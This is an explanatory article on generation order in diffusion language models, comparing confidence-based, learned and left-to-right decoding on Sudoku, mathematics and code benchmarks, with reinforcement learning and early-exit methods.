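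The gap between the two rules also looks specific to Kim and colleagues' set-up. He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, solved 80.2% of puzzles from the same collection with the probability rule. Their model had 21.5 million parameters and filled one cell per step, whereas Kim and colleagues used 50 steps per board and added random noise to the ranking.

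### Filling the forced cell first

A 4 × 4 Sudoku can show why generation order matters. Every row, column and 2 × 2 corner square must contain each digit from 1 to 4 once.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| Row 2 | 3 | ? | ? | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | ? | ? | 3 |
| Row 4 | ? | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All seven blanks need a 1 or a 4, and a solver can fill them without guessing by starting with the ones constrained by the 1 in the bottom right corner. That 1 rules out another 1 in its row, column and square, so the blanks at the bottom left, at the top right and at row 3, column 3 must be 4. The blanks at the top left, at row 2, column 3 and at row 3, column 2 must then be 1, which leaves a 4 for the last blank.

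A left-to-right model has to start at the top left. That cell's row, column and square contain only 2s and 3s, so a model that checks only these direct constraints would give 1 and 4 equal chances. If it writes a 4, the board has no solution, and the model cannot take the digit back. To get the cell right, it has to work out the 4 at the top right or the one at the bottom left in the single pass before it writes anything. These chains of deduction can be much longer on a 9 × 9 board.

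Kim and colleagues explain the same problem more generally. Some of the fill-in problems a diffusion model trains on are far harder than others. In the paper's theoretical examples, a sequence contains some freely chosen values and others computed from them. Computing values from the free ones is easy, but if standard conjectures hold, there are cases where no efficient algorithm can recover the free values from a few of the computed ones. A model that picks its own order can often avoid these hard cases. In one artificial test with 25 free values and 275 computed ones, a model using random order got 78.1% of the computed values right, barely more than the 75% that naive guessing gives. Choosing the order by margin raised this to 93.8%.

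They also trained autoregressive networks on ordinary text with the positions shuffled. These networks predicted the text less well than networks trained left to right, but the gap shrank as the shuffled order came closer to the normal one. Text evidently has a good default order that puzzles lack, so a gain on Sudoku is weak evidence of a gain on text.

### What the uncommitted positions contribute

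Order is only part of the explanation. In the small grid, the top right cell determines the top left one. A diffusion model predicts both at every step while they are blank, and its attention layers let each position use intermediate results from the other. The model can therefore work on the 4 while it predicts the 1, without committing either. He and colleagues use the term "latent tokens" for positions that a model has predicted but not yet committed.

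He and colleagues measured the effect of attention between masked positions by training a second diffusion model without it. In this model, each position uses only itself and the tokens already committed. They tested both models on Sudoku, Zebra puzzles and Countdown, a game in which players combine five given numbers to reach a target.

| Order | Masked positions | Sudoku | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
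| Random | isolated | 4.1% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Random | connected | 12.1% | 26.6% | 17.9% |
| Highest probability | isolated | 68.1% | 71.5% | 18.4% |
| Highest probability | connected | 80.2% | 96.9% | 27.3% |

Connecting the masked positions helps in every case. On Sudoku it adds 8 to 12 points, while choosing the order adds 64 to 68. On Countdown each change adds about 9 points. The probability rule achieved this even though He and colleagues let it choose among only eight randomly drawn positions at each step, so most of the benefit doesn't require searching the whole board.

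The isolated model also processes only about half as many tokens, so it might do worse because it computes less. A further experiment with 36 × 36 boards makes this unlikely. He et al. gave left-to-right models extra masked positions to the right of the next token. Adding more of these positions improved the boards when the models were trained to predict the digits there, but made the boards worse when training scored only the next token. Extra computation helps only if the model has learned to use it to predict the missing cells.

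A left-to-right model can therefore benefit from latent tokens too. He and colleagues trained one to predict all the remaining tokens at each step but commit to only the next one. Its accuracy rose from 5.5% to 53.6% on Sudoku, from 54.7% to 68.8% on Zebra and from 2.6% to 8.6% on Countdown. On Sudoku and Zebra it beat the diffusion model that used a random order, but not the one that chose its order by probability. Some of ordinary autoregressive models' weakness on these puzzles thus comes from predicting a single token at a time, and changing the order alone would not fix it.

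This also affects how to interpret experiments that run LLaDA or Dream strictly from left to right. Even in that order, a diffusion model is not equivalent to an ordinary autoregressive model, because the masks to the right of the current token give the network more positions at which to compute.

### Learning the order instead of fixing a rule

Confidence-based rules account only for the next step, so they may pick a cell that is easy to fill but does little to determine the others. In *Scheduling Thoughts*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a small extra network to choose the order while keeping the diffusion model frozen. The network scores each masked position using its top probability, entropy and location. The diffusion model then fills the position with the highest score.

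They call the method Self-Aware Scheduling. Training works as follows:

1. Take a problem with a known solution and mask the solution.
2. Let the small network choose a position, and record the logarithm of the probability that the frozen model gives to the correct token there.
3. Reveal the correct token, whatever the model would have written, and continue until no masks remain.
4. Add up the logarithms. The sum is the reward for this order.
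5. Try several orders on the same problem, and adjust the small network to make the above-average ones more likely.

In symbols, the reward for a solution x and an order o₁, …, oₙ is

R = Σ log p(correct token at position oⱼ | correct tokens at positions o₁, …, oⱼ₋₁), where the sum runs over j from 1 to n.

In the 4 × 4 grid, a model that checks only direct constraints would give the correct digit at the top left a probability of 0.5. Once that digit is revealed, the model is certain of each remaining blank in reading order, so reading order earns a reward of log 0.5, or about −0.69. Starting with the forced cells earns 0, the highest possible reward. Xu and colleagues prove that all orders would earn the same reward for a perfect model. The method finds the order that best suits the errors of a particular model.

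They tested it on 9 × 9 Sudoku with a diffusion model of about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on a million puzzles. Training the small network took only 1,000 puzzles.

| Order | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Random | 62.7% |
| Human solving order | 76.6% |
| Largest margin | 80.0% |
| Lowest entropy | 81.0% |
| Highest probability | 82.0% |
| Learned | 91.8% |

Margin has no advantage over probability here, which supports the view that the huge gap in the 2025 experiment was specific to its set-up. More surprisingly, an order based on human solving strategies did worse than simple confidence. But when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model on a fixed order, the human order reached 97.8% and the learned one 97.5%. The human order was evidently good, but the model had not at first been trained to follow it.

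The gains on mathematics and code are less clear. The table shows accuracy for LLaDA-8B when it decodes one token per step on a canvas of 256 positions. The middle column shows the highest accuracy among the probability, margin and entropy rules in each setting.

| Task and decoding | Best simple rule | Learned order |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, unrestricted | 64.0% | 76.0% |
| GSM8K, blocks of 64 | 79.4% | 81.0% |
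| GSM8K, blocks of 32 | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| MBPP, unrestricted | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| MBPP, blocks of 64 | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| MBPP, blocks of 32 | 38.7% | 40.0% |

Xu and colleagues estimate error margins of about 1.7 points for GSM8K and 1 point for MBPP, so only the 12-point gain clearly exceeds them. That gain occurs in unrestricted decoding, where simple rules are weakest, and the learned order without blocks still scores lower than a simple rule with blocks. On a shorter canvas of 128 positions without blocks, plain left-to-right decoding scored 75.4% on GSM8K and the learned order scored 66.0%. With blocks of 32, the learned order led by 78.8% to 75.6%. For arithmetic word problems, a learned order seems to work best when another constraint already keeps it roughly left to right.

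The method adds little to the running time, 1.67% in one measurement. Xu and colleagues acknowledge one weakness, which is that the small network trains on boards and texts where every earlier token is correct but in use has to work with the model's mistakes. The network also learns to choose only one position at a time. When they used it to commit four tokens per step in blocks of 64, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81% to 61%.

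### Why confidence stays close to home

*Early Decisions Matter* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that unrestricted decoding, when guided by confidence, tends to fill positions next to ones it has already filled, which is called proximity bias. A mistake then spreads to neighbouring positions, and the result depends heavily on where decoding began. On a Sudoku board written row by row, the cell directly below another is nine positions away, so a preference for nearby positions has little to do with which cells constrain each other.

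*Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) demonstrates the bias with a simple intervention. Placing a single space three quarters of the way along a blank canvas was enough to make decoding spread outward from that point. A space gives almost no information about the answer, so the model's confidence depended more on having a neighbour than on the neighbour's content. Without an inserted token, confidence-based decoders often begin at both ends of the canvas and work inward, partly because fixed training templates make the tokens at the edges easy to predict.

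The padding problem in LLaDA seems to involve the same bias. *Optimizing Denoising Trajectories in dLLMs* (2026) follows one GSM8K problem step by step. Positions near the end of the canvas attend mostly to other masks and are fixed early as end-of-text tokens. The probability of end-of-text then jumps at neighbouring positions, and the padding spreads towards the middle. This is a single example, but it suggests why lowering the confidence of end-of-text tokens can change much more than the last few positions.

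If early choices shape everything after them, a better order should matter most at the start. *Where-to-Unmask* (2026) tests this with an ideal order, computed with access to the correct text. The experiment divides each run into ten equal stretches and replaces the ideal order in one of them. Accuracy usually falls most when the replaced stretch is early. Using the ideal order for about the first half of the run, and ordinary margin after that, keeps most of its benefit. Sudoku with LLaDA is a partial exception, because margin does almost as well as the ideal order even in the early steps, although random choices there still clearly reduce accuracy. The clues on the board probably give the model enough to start from, whereas a written solution starts with nothing filled in.

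The remedy in *Early Decisions Matter* follows the same logic. A lightweight planner guides the choice of the first tokens and a temperature adjustment suppresses end-of-text tokens, then decoding proceeds as usual. The paper reports substantial overall gains on reasoning and planning tasks with little extra computation.

The layout of the prompt can also change the decoding order. *Where to Place the Query?* (2026) reports that the model decodes almost strictly from left to right when the question comes after the worked examples in the prompt. If the question comes before or among the examples, the model fills in both ends of the response first and the middle last. Left-to-right decoding suits GSM8K, while the ends-first order suits Sudoku. Anyone comparing decoding orders therefore has to keep the prompt layout fixed.

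### Waiting for the tokens that matter

Another possible rule for the 4 × 4 grid is to fill a cell only after the cells it depends on. Berrayana, Malon and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, call this dependency-ready decoding. On 120 small Sudoku puzzles, they revealed the seven cells that share a row, column or square with a target cell. LLaDA got the target wrong 1.0% of the time and Dream never did. When they revealed seven unrelated cells instead, the error rates were 60.2% for LLaDA and 19.6% for Dream.

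Berrayana and colleagues found the same effect in a word problem about the total price of three pairs of shorts at $16.50 a pair, three pairs of trousers at $22.50 and three pairs of shoes at $42. With the highest-probability rule, the model wrote the products before the numbers being multiplied. It wrote 49 and 67 instead of 49.50 and 67.50, and got a total of $242. When the researchers blocked each result until its inputs were visible, the same model got the correct total, $243.

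They could impose that rule by hand because they knew which numbers depended on which. A general decoder has to estimate the dependencies. In 2026, other researchers published the Dependency-Oriented Sampler (DOS), which estimates them from attention, the weights with which each position draws on the others. At every step, DOS fills in the masked position that attends most to tokens already in place. Berrayana and colleagues compared DOS with other decoders at one token per step and without blocks, and added a left-to-right baseline that earlier work had left out.

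The table shows their results on puzzles. In Trip Planning, the model must write an itinerary that satisfies a set of constraints, and this version of Countdown uses three numbers. The Sudoku figures are percentages of correct cells, so they aren't comparable with the figures above for solved puzzles.

| Model and order | Sudoku | Trip Planning | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, left to right | 21.7% | 6.7% | 32.4% |
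| LLaDA, DOS | 21.7% | 5.8% | 32.4% |
| LLaDA, highest probability | 39.6% | 10.4% | 36.3% |
| Dream, left to right | 49.4% | 11.9% | 45.3% |
| Dream, DOS | 49.4% | 11.9% | 45.3% |
| Dream, highest probability | 70.1% | 15.9% | 54.7% |

A free order thus helps on puzzles even in general-purpose models not trained specifically on Sudoku. Dream gains about as much as LLaDA, although it was adapted from an autoregressive model. DOS gets none of this benefit because its order is almost exactly left to right. On GSM8K with LLaDA, DOS beats the highest-probability rule by 13 points, but its score of 76.95% is identical to that of left-to-right decoding.

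The collapse may come from how the models encode position, which tends to weaken attention with distance, at least in the first layer. The prompt's tokens are already committed and sit at the left, so the first blank after them usually attends to committed tokens more than any other blank does. DOS fills that blank, and then the next one has the strongest attention to committed tokens. Using attention from later layers loosened this pattern on some tasks, mainly with Dream, but did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

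Much of the earlier advantage of DOS over confidence-based decoding also came from padding. The original comparison did not suppress end-of-text tokens. When Berrayana and colleagues suppressed them, the accuracy of the highest-probability rule on GSM8K rose from 50.5% to 63.8% with LLaDA, and from 37.8% to 80.6% with Dream, about level with DOS.

To separate the idea of waiting for dependencies from its attention-based version, they define dependency by its effect on predictions. Take a masked position v and another masked position u. Reveal the correct token at u, and measure how far the prediction at v moves:

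Δ(v ← u) = KL(prediction at v with u revealed ‖ prediction at v now).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats. The Pre-Commit score μ(v) is the largest Δ over all the other masked positions. A high score means some missing token could still change the prediction substantially.

Berrayana and colleagues then prove that if

margin at v > √(2μ(v)),

revealing any single missing token cannot change the top choice at v. The proof is short. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of at most μ can move the probability of any one token by at most √(μ/2). In the worst case, the leader loses that much and a rival gains it, so the gap shrinks by at most 2√(μ/2) = √(2μ). A larger gap survives.

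In the 4 × 4 grid, the top left cell starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of two digits, so its margin is 0. Revealing the 4 at the top right makes the cell certain to be 1, which gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, and a threshold of 1.18. The guarantee fails because no margin can exceed 1. A forced cell might have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 that would change only to 0.99 and 0.01. Its divergence is about 0.003 and its threshold about 0.08, far below its margin of 0.96. The margin rule already picks the forced cell without using any information about dependencies.

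On 100 full-size Sudoku puzzles with Dream, Berrayana and colleagues checked each committed digit by revealing every other blank, one at a time:

| Could one revealed cell change the digit? | Margin rule: share of digits | Correct | Left to right: share of digits | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, the inequality guarantees it | 62.9% | 76.8% | 47.4% | 73.1% |
| No, though the inequality does not apply | 13.3% | 56.9% | 12.1% | 70.4% |
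| Yes | 23.9% | 7.5% | 40.5% | 20.7% |

The margin rule makes fewer premature choices than left-to-right decoding, which fits its higher accuracy. About a quarter of the guaranteed digits were still wrong, so stability does not ensure correctness. Correcting some of those errors may require revealing two or more cells. But premature digits account for more than half of each decoder's errors, and under the margin rule nearly a quarter of all digits are premature. A decoder that could recognise those cells and wait could improve on confidence-based decoding, but it could not use the Pre-Commit score to find them, because computing the score requires the solution.

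## Mathematics and code: free order against left-to-right order

In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni and colleagues argue that free order reduces the range of solutions a model can find on mathematics and coding, though they accept that it helps on Sudoku. They base this argument on repeated attempts at the same problem. With a single attempt, free order often does as well as left-to-right order or better.

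### Counting solutions over many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. To estimate it, experimenters generate n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

which they average over all the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k samples contains no correct one. If 1 of 4 samples is correct and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, and three of them miss the correct sample. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

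Attempts differ because the decoder samples tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. At zero, the decoder always picks the most likely token.

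Ni and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B on GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP. They used 256 positions, 256 steps and a temperature of 0.6. The free-order runs decoded by confidence in blocks of 32, so the order was free only within each block. The left-to-right runs used the same weights. The table shows their results for LLaDA-8B, including a random order tested separately.

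| Order and number of attempts | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based, 1 | 78.6% | 30.4% | 40.5% | 40.7% |
| Left to right, 1 | 78.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Random, 1 | 43.3% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| Confidence-based, 128 | 97.0% | 71.4% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Left to right, 128 | 99.0% | 75.6% | 83.0% | 78.7% |
| Random, 128 | 97.5% | 70.6% | 64.9% | 71.8% |

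On HumanEval, left-to-right decoding scores 6 points lower than free-order decoding with one attempt per problem, but 16 points higher with 128. The gap is much smaller on GSM8K, where 128 attempts are enough to solve nearly every problem with either decoding order. Dream and LLaDA-1.5 also gain more from extra attempts when they decode from left to right.

To check whether free order found different solutions rather than fewer, Ni and colleagues gave LLaDA 1,024 attempts at each problem. Of the 164 problems in HumanEval, the model solved 35 (21.3%) only in left-to-right order and one (0.6%) only in free order.

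They also varied the block size on HumanEval, where a block of one position is strict left-to-right order. Pass@k fell steadily as the blocks grew, for k of 8, 32 and 128. The effect is therefore not specific to blocks of 32, at least for this model and benchmark.

### How much of the freedom the models use

A decoder that can generate tokens in any order may still go mostly from left to right. To measure this, Gong, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter code model in *DiffuCoder*, which Apple released in 2025. They adapted the model from the autoregressive Qwen2.5-Coder using 130 billion tokens of code.

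Gong and colleagues define two scores, each equal to 1 for strict left-to-right decoding:

- Local autoregressiveness is the share of steps at which the new token continues an unbroken run with the k tokens committed just before it.
- Global autoregressiveness is the share of steps at which the new token fills one of the k left-most masks.

The unrestricted run on Mia's pens committed positions in the order 5, 1, 6, 3, 4, 2. The first step has no predecessor, so the local score covers the other five. With k = 1, only the step from 3 to 4 moves to the next position on the right, which gives a local score of 1/5. The global score is 1/3 because two of the six tokens, at positions 1 and 2, filled the left-most mask.

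Real models scored closer to 1 than to 0 on both measures, even without blocks. They generated code in a less left-to-right order than mathematics, sometimes filling in later tokens while leaving gaps near the beginning. The adapted models may have inherited some of this left-to-right tendency, but Gong and colleagues attribute it mainly to the structure of text. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to between 1.0 and 1.2 made the order less left-to-right and also increased Pass@k. In a diffusion model, temperature changes which positions look most certain, so it affects the order as well as the tokens.

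### What happens at "Therefore"

Ni and colleagues found that the tokens free order postpones on MATH-500 are disproportionately connectives and sentence openings such as "Therefore", "Thus", "Since", "Let" and "Consider". Earlier research on autoregressive models had identified such words as forks, where the next token is uncertain and the choice determines the direction of the argument.

In their account, a left-to-right decoder has to choose at the fork while several continuations are still possible, so repeated attempts take different branches. A confidence-based decoder skips the fork and commits easier tokens further on. When it returns, the later text has already narrowed the choice to connectives that fit it.

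To test this, Ni and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's prediction when it committed each connective. Entropy was much lower in free order than in left-to-right order, and the same was true for a wider list of 26 connectives. Averaged over all tokens, entropy was about the same in both orders. They call the drop in entropy at the forks "entropy degradation".

The measurement fits their explanation, but low entropy at a connective doesn't by itself mean fewer solutions. Suppose a line can begin with "Since" or "Let", each with probability 50%, and each word has a single, different continuation. From left to right, the connective has one bit of entropy and the continuation has none. If the decoder samples the continuation first, the continuation has one bit and the connective has none. Either way, half of the attempts produce each version. Free order loses solutions only if the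 decoder also fails to sample the alternatives among the tokens it fills in first.

### Does temperature explain the gap?

A higher temperature makes sampling less cautious, but it did not bring free order level with left-to-right order when Ni and colleagues tested both on HumanEval with up to 256 attempts. Left-to-right decoding did best at a temperature of about 0.6 and deteriorated above 1. Free order did best at higher temperatures, but its best setting still scored below the best left-to-right setting. Ni and colleagues suggest that high temperatures also disturb tokens that need to be exact, such as code syntax.

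*Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (Jeon, Jeon and colleagues, September 2026), a reply, puts most of the blame on the decoding rule. It points out that researchers use the name "confidence-based decoding" for two procedures. The one in Ni and colleagues' main comparison samples a candidate token at every masked position, then keeps the candidate with the highest probability and discards the rest. The other chooses the position whose most likely token has the highest probability, then samples a token there and keeps it, however low its probability. The two procedures are identical at temperature zero but differ when the decoder samples at random.

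The difference can be very large. Suppose a blank line of ten tokens has two possible versions, A with probability 60% and B with 40%, and they differ at every position, so the first token committed determines the whole line. If the decoder chooses a position before sampling a token, it writes version B in 40% of attempts. If it samples a candidate token at all ten positions and keeps the most probable one, a single candidate from A beats every candidate from B. The decoder then writes version B only when all ten candidates come from B, which happens with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%.

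Temperature barely changes this. As *FEROM* (2026) explains, LLaDA's released decoder uses temperature to sample the candidates but ranks them by their original probabilities. Even an infinite temperature, which would make A and B equally likely for each candidate, would raise version B's chance only to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

Jeon and colleagues found the same suppression in LLaDA. On GSM8K at a temperature of 1.2, more than a third of the tokens committed by the position-first rule were not the model's top choice, compared with about 1% under the discarding rule. Because almost none of the unusual tokens reach the text under the discarding rule, disturbed syntax is unlikely to explain the weak results of free order, at least up to that temperature. The attempts still differ somewhat, mainly because random candidates change the order in which positions are filled.

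They then repeated the Pass@k comparison on LLaDA-8B and LLaDA-1.5, with the same four benchmarks, blocks of 32 and a temperature of 0.6. With up to 64 attempts, the position-first rule did about as well as left-to-right decoding. This rule also selects high-confidence positions first and can therefore postpone connectives, so postponement alone cannot explain most of the gap.

One result from Ni and colleagues complicates this. Choosing positions by entropy or by margin improved Pass@k but still left it below left-to-right decoding. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies both as rules that choose the position before sampling the token. If Ni and colleagues ran them that way, removing the discarding step should have closed more of the gap. But published descriptions and released code often differ on this point, as Jeon and colleagues document for several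 other projects, so the conflict may come from how the rules were implemented.

Fang and colleagues also prove a limit on diversity. If a decoder commits a token only when its top probability is at least 1 − δ, the entropy of a text of L tokens is at most

L · [−δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) + δ log(V − 1)],

where V is the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and δ = 0.05, this allows the equivalent of at most 2.1 equally likely choices per token. That sounds restrictive, but over 256 tokens it still permits about 10⁸² equally likely texts. The proof shows that confidence rules cap diversity, but the cap is too loose to explain why a model misses a particular solution. Their own sampler favours tokens that leave promising completions open, and they report a better balance between single-attempt accuracy and Pass@k than with either confidence-based or random order.

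### Making the order less predictable

Another way to recover solutions is to choose positions at random, favoring confident ones. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) controls the strength of this preference with a second temperature, the position temperature. At a setting of 1, a position with confidence 0.8 is twice as likely to be filled next as one with confidence 0.4. Lower settings approach the usual strict ranking by confidence, and higher ones approach a uniformly random order.

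Olausson and colleagues first reproduced the gap between free and left-to-right order that Ni and colleagues had found on LLaDA and Dream. Randomising the positions closed nearly all of it, except for Dream on HumanEval. Their explanation is that forks now have some chance of being filled before the text around them. But their method also gives less probable candidates a chance to survive, so its success fits Jeon and colleagues' explanation just as well.

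It worked less well on LLaDA2-mini and SDAR, two models converted from autoregressive ones with about 200 billion and 50 billion tokens of diffusion training, compared with 2.3 trillion for LLaDA. A model with little diffusion training may do poorly when filling positions in an unusual order. If so, left-to-right decoding would keep a real advantage.

Olausson and colleagues also randomised a confidence threshold, so that the model could commit several tokens per step. This solved slightly fewer problems than left-to-right decoding for the same number of attempts, but more for the same number of passes through the network. On MATH-500, it needed about 4,000 passes per problem to exceed 70%, while left-to-right decoding needed about 8,000.

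Free order can even solve more problems than left-to-right order with the same number of attempts. Jeon and colleagues changed only the first step, sampling a token at the position with the highest entropy, and then used the position-first rule as before. With 64 attempts, this method solved 69.7% of the HumanEval problems that a single deterministic run had missed, while left-to-right decoding solved 54.5%. They used a higher temperature for that first token, but the same increase helped left-to-right decoding much less. This fits the finding in *Early Decisions Matter* that a free-order run depends heavily on where it starts.

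### Training from left to right

Ni and colleagues care about Pass@k mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of solutions to each problem, scores them, and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

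Each correct solution scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of tokens in the correct solutions and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

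GRPO requires the probability of each solution the model generates. In free order, the model can generate the same text in a vast number of orders, and the exact probability is a sum over all of them. Earlier methods approximate this sum. Ni and colleagues avoid the problem by generating the training solutions strictly from left to right, a method they call JustGRPO. The probability of a solution is then the ordinary autoregressive product, which the network can compute exactly.

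The exact calculation takes a lot of compute because it needs a separate pass for every position. A faster version evaluates only the 25% of positions with the highest entropy. On GSM8K, it reached accuracy comparable to the full method's in less time. The full method compared well with ESPO, an approximate method.

JustGRPO doesn't alter the network's architecture, so users can still decode in free order or in parallel after training. In the main tests, the trained LLaDA used ordinary confidence-based decoding in blocks of 32. It scored 89.1% on GSM8K and 45.1% on MATH-500 with 256 positions. With the entropy-bounded sampler on MBPP, it beat the untrained model by 10.6 points at one token per step and by 25.5 points at about five. Left-to-right training evidently made parallel decoding more robust.

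Training with one random order, fixed throughout, also gives exact probabilities, so it helps separate their effect from that of left-to-right order. When Ni and colleagues ran the same training this way, GSM8K accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 82.2%. Exact probabilities are therefore not enough to explain the improvement. However, a fixed random order is a weak baseline because it forces the model to write tokens long before their context exists, which a confidence-based or learned order would avoid.

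### Training the order as well

Eight months earlier, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models*, had taken the opposite approach. They treat the whole denoising run as a chain of thought, whose intermediate stages need not be grammatical or follow reading order. Their method, DCoLT, trains the model to choose both the positions and the tokens:

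1. A small added module scores every masked position.
2. The decoder draws positions at random, favouring those with high scores.
3. The language model samples a token for each chosen position.
4. At the end of the run, the final answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO makes all the choices in the above-average runs more likely, including the choices of position.

DCoLT also avoids the sum over orders by computing the probability of the run that took place, which is the product of the probabilities of its recorded choices. Left-to-right order is therefore not the only way to make the calculation tractable.

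DCoLT raised LLaDA's accuracy from 78.3% to 88.1% on GSM8K, from 38.9% to 44.6% on the full MATH test set, from 40.2% to 51.6% on MBPP and from 39.6% to 59.1% on HumanEval. In the GSM8K examples, the trained model tends to fill in numbers and key facts first and words such as "of" and "the" later. But Huang and colleagues used blocks of only eight tokens, so the text as a whole was still generated from left to right.

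A separate test trained only the position module and left the language model unchanged. With 64 steps, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47.27% to 69.24%, so order clearly matters in that setting. Training both parts raised accuracy to 81.06%. However, the model committed four tokens per step on a 256-token canvas, so some of the gain may come from choosing tokens that are safe to commit together. The experiment also did not include training the language model with an ordinary confidence-based order, so it does not show how much the learned order adds after full training.

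In a smaller experiment that allowed more freedom in generation order, Huang and colleagues trained a diffusion model with about 400 million parameters on word problems whose solutions are short chains of equations. The model learned an order with little left-to-right tendency and solved 57.0% of the GSM8K test problems. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained to write its steps from left to right, solved 43.9%. This shows that a non-linear order can work for arithmetic, though the two models differ in more than order.

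The next table compares the main results on LLaDA with 256 positions. ESPO and SPG are earlier reinforcement learning methods that keep free order and approximate the probability of a solution. Ni and colleagues reran both on mathematics with settings matched to their own, but took ESPO's code results from its original paper. They also measured DCoLT's MATH-500 score using its released model.

| Training method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
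|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPO | 84.7% | 40.3% | 42.1% | 44.6% |
| SPG | 86.9% | 41.8% | not reported | not reported |
| DCoLT | 88.1% | 41.1% | 59.1% | 51.6% |
| JustGRPO | 89.1% | 45.1% | 49.4% | 52.4% |

JustGRPO is much simpler than DCoLT and does at least as well on three of the four benchmarks, although its one-point leads on GSM8K and MBPP could be due to chance. On HumanEval, DCoLT solves about 16 more of the 164 problems. The methods used different training data, with about 49,000 coding problems for DCoLT and 21,000 for JustGRPO, so the table can't show which order is better for training.

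### Is Pass@k a fair guide to training?

Ni and colleagues treat Pass@k as an estimate of how well a model can perform after reinforcement learning. This training can only reinforce correct solutions that the model samples, and some research on autoregressive models suggests that it mostly makes solutions the model can already produce more likely. On this view, free order's lower Pass@k means that reinforcement learning can achieve less with free order than with left-to-right order.

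So far, though, the trained models are well below either ceiling. Before any training, LLaDA in free order solved 67.1% of HumanEval and 71.4% of MATH-500 within 128 attempts. JustGRPO reached 49.4% and 45.1% with one attempt, and even DCoLT's 59.1% on HumanEval is below the free-order figure. These methods are probably not limited by a shortage of solutions that appear only once in a hundred or more attempts.

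JustGRPO also samples only 16 solutions per problem in training, so at any point those 16 need to include both successes and failures. Pass@1024 is a poor guide to whether they will, and pass@128 can be misleading too. On GSM8K, random order and confidence-based order have similar pass@128 scores (97.5% and 97.0%), but a single attempt succeeds 43.3% of the time with random order and 78.6% with confidence-based order. On mathematics benchmarks, many attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

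Direct training comparisons give mixed support for using Pass@k to predict which sampler will train the better model. Olausson and colleagues trained LLaDA with each sampler for 72 hours on the same hardware. On GSM8K, training completed about 44,000 steps with the randomised threshold and 21,000 with left-to-right sampling, and the randomised threshold produced a model that was as good or better. But models trained with an ordinary threshold were often just as good, even though that sampler had found fewer solutions for the same number of passes. All these runs used a fast, biased estimate of each solution's probability, so left-to-right sampling may do better with JustGRPO's exact calculation.

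Jeon and colleagues took three training methods, including JustGRPO, and replaced left-to-right sampling with their high-entropy first step. Under equal computing budgets, accuracy improved in all twelve comparisons across the four benchmarks, by 2.0 to 3.6 points on GSM8K but by only 0.6 points on MBPP. With JustGRPO, GSM8K accuracy rose from 81.05% to 83.17%. Both figures are well below the 89.1% that Ni and colleagues reached with larger groups and a different training budget, so the advantage might shrink or disappear with longer training.

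## Stopping early once the answer has settled

At every denoising step, a diffusion model predicts an answer, even while the answer's positions are still masked. If that prediction has settled, the remaining steps only write out reasoning that will not change it, so a decoder can exit early and skip them. Early exit can be combined with samplers that save passes by committing several tokens per step.

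A decoder that stops early may keep a guess that later steps would have changed. The main evidence that this risk is small comes from *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

### When the correct answer first appears

Li and colleagues ran LLaDA-8B on GSM8K with a canvas of 256 positions and recorded the model's most likely token at every position after every step. For each problem, they noted when these top predictions first matched the correct answer. They repeated the runs with the suffix "Answer:" already placed near the end of the canvas. The table gives the share of runs that had matched the correct answer by each point.

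| Order | By 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Confidence-based, blocks of 32, with suffix | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random, one block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| Random, one block of 256, with suffix | 94.6% | not reported |

They call this early answer convergence, and their abstract says that up to 97% of GSM8K problems "can be decoded correctly using only half of the refinement steps". That overstates the result, because the 97.2% is a share of only the runs that ended with the correct answer. In a separate test with 128 positions, the model solved 63.8% of the problems with random order and 71.3% with confidence-based order, so the problems solved with random order may also be easier on average.

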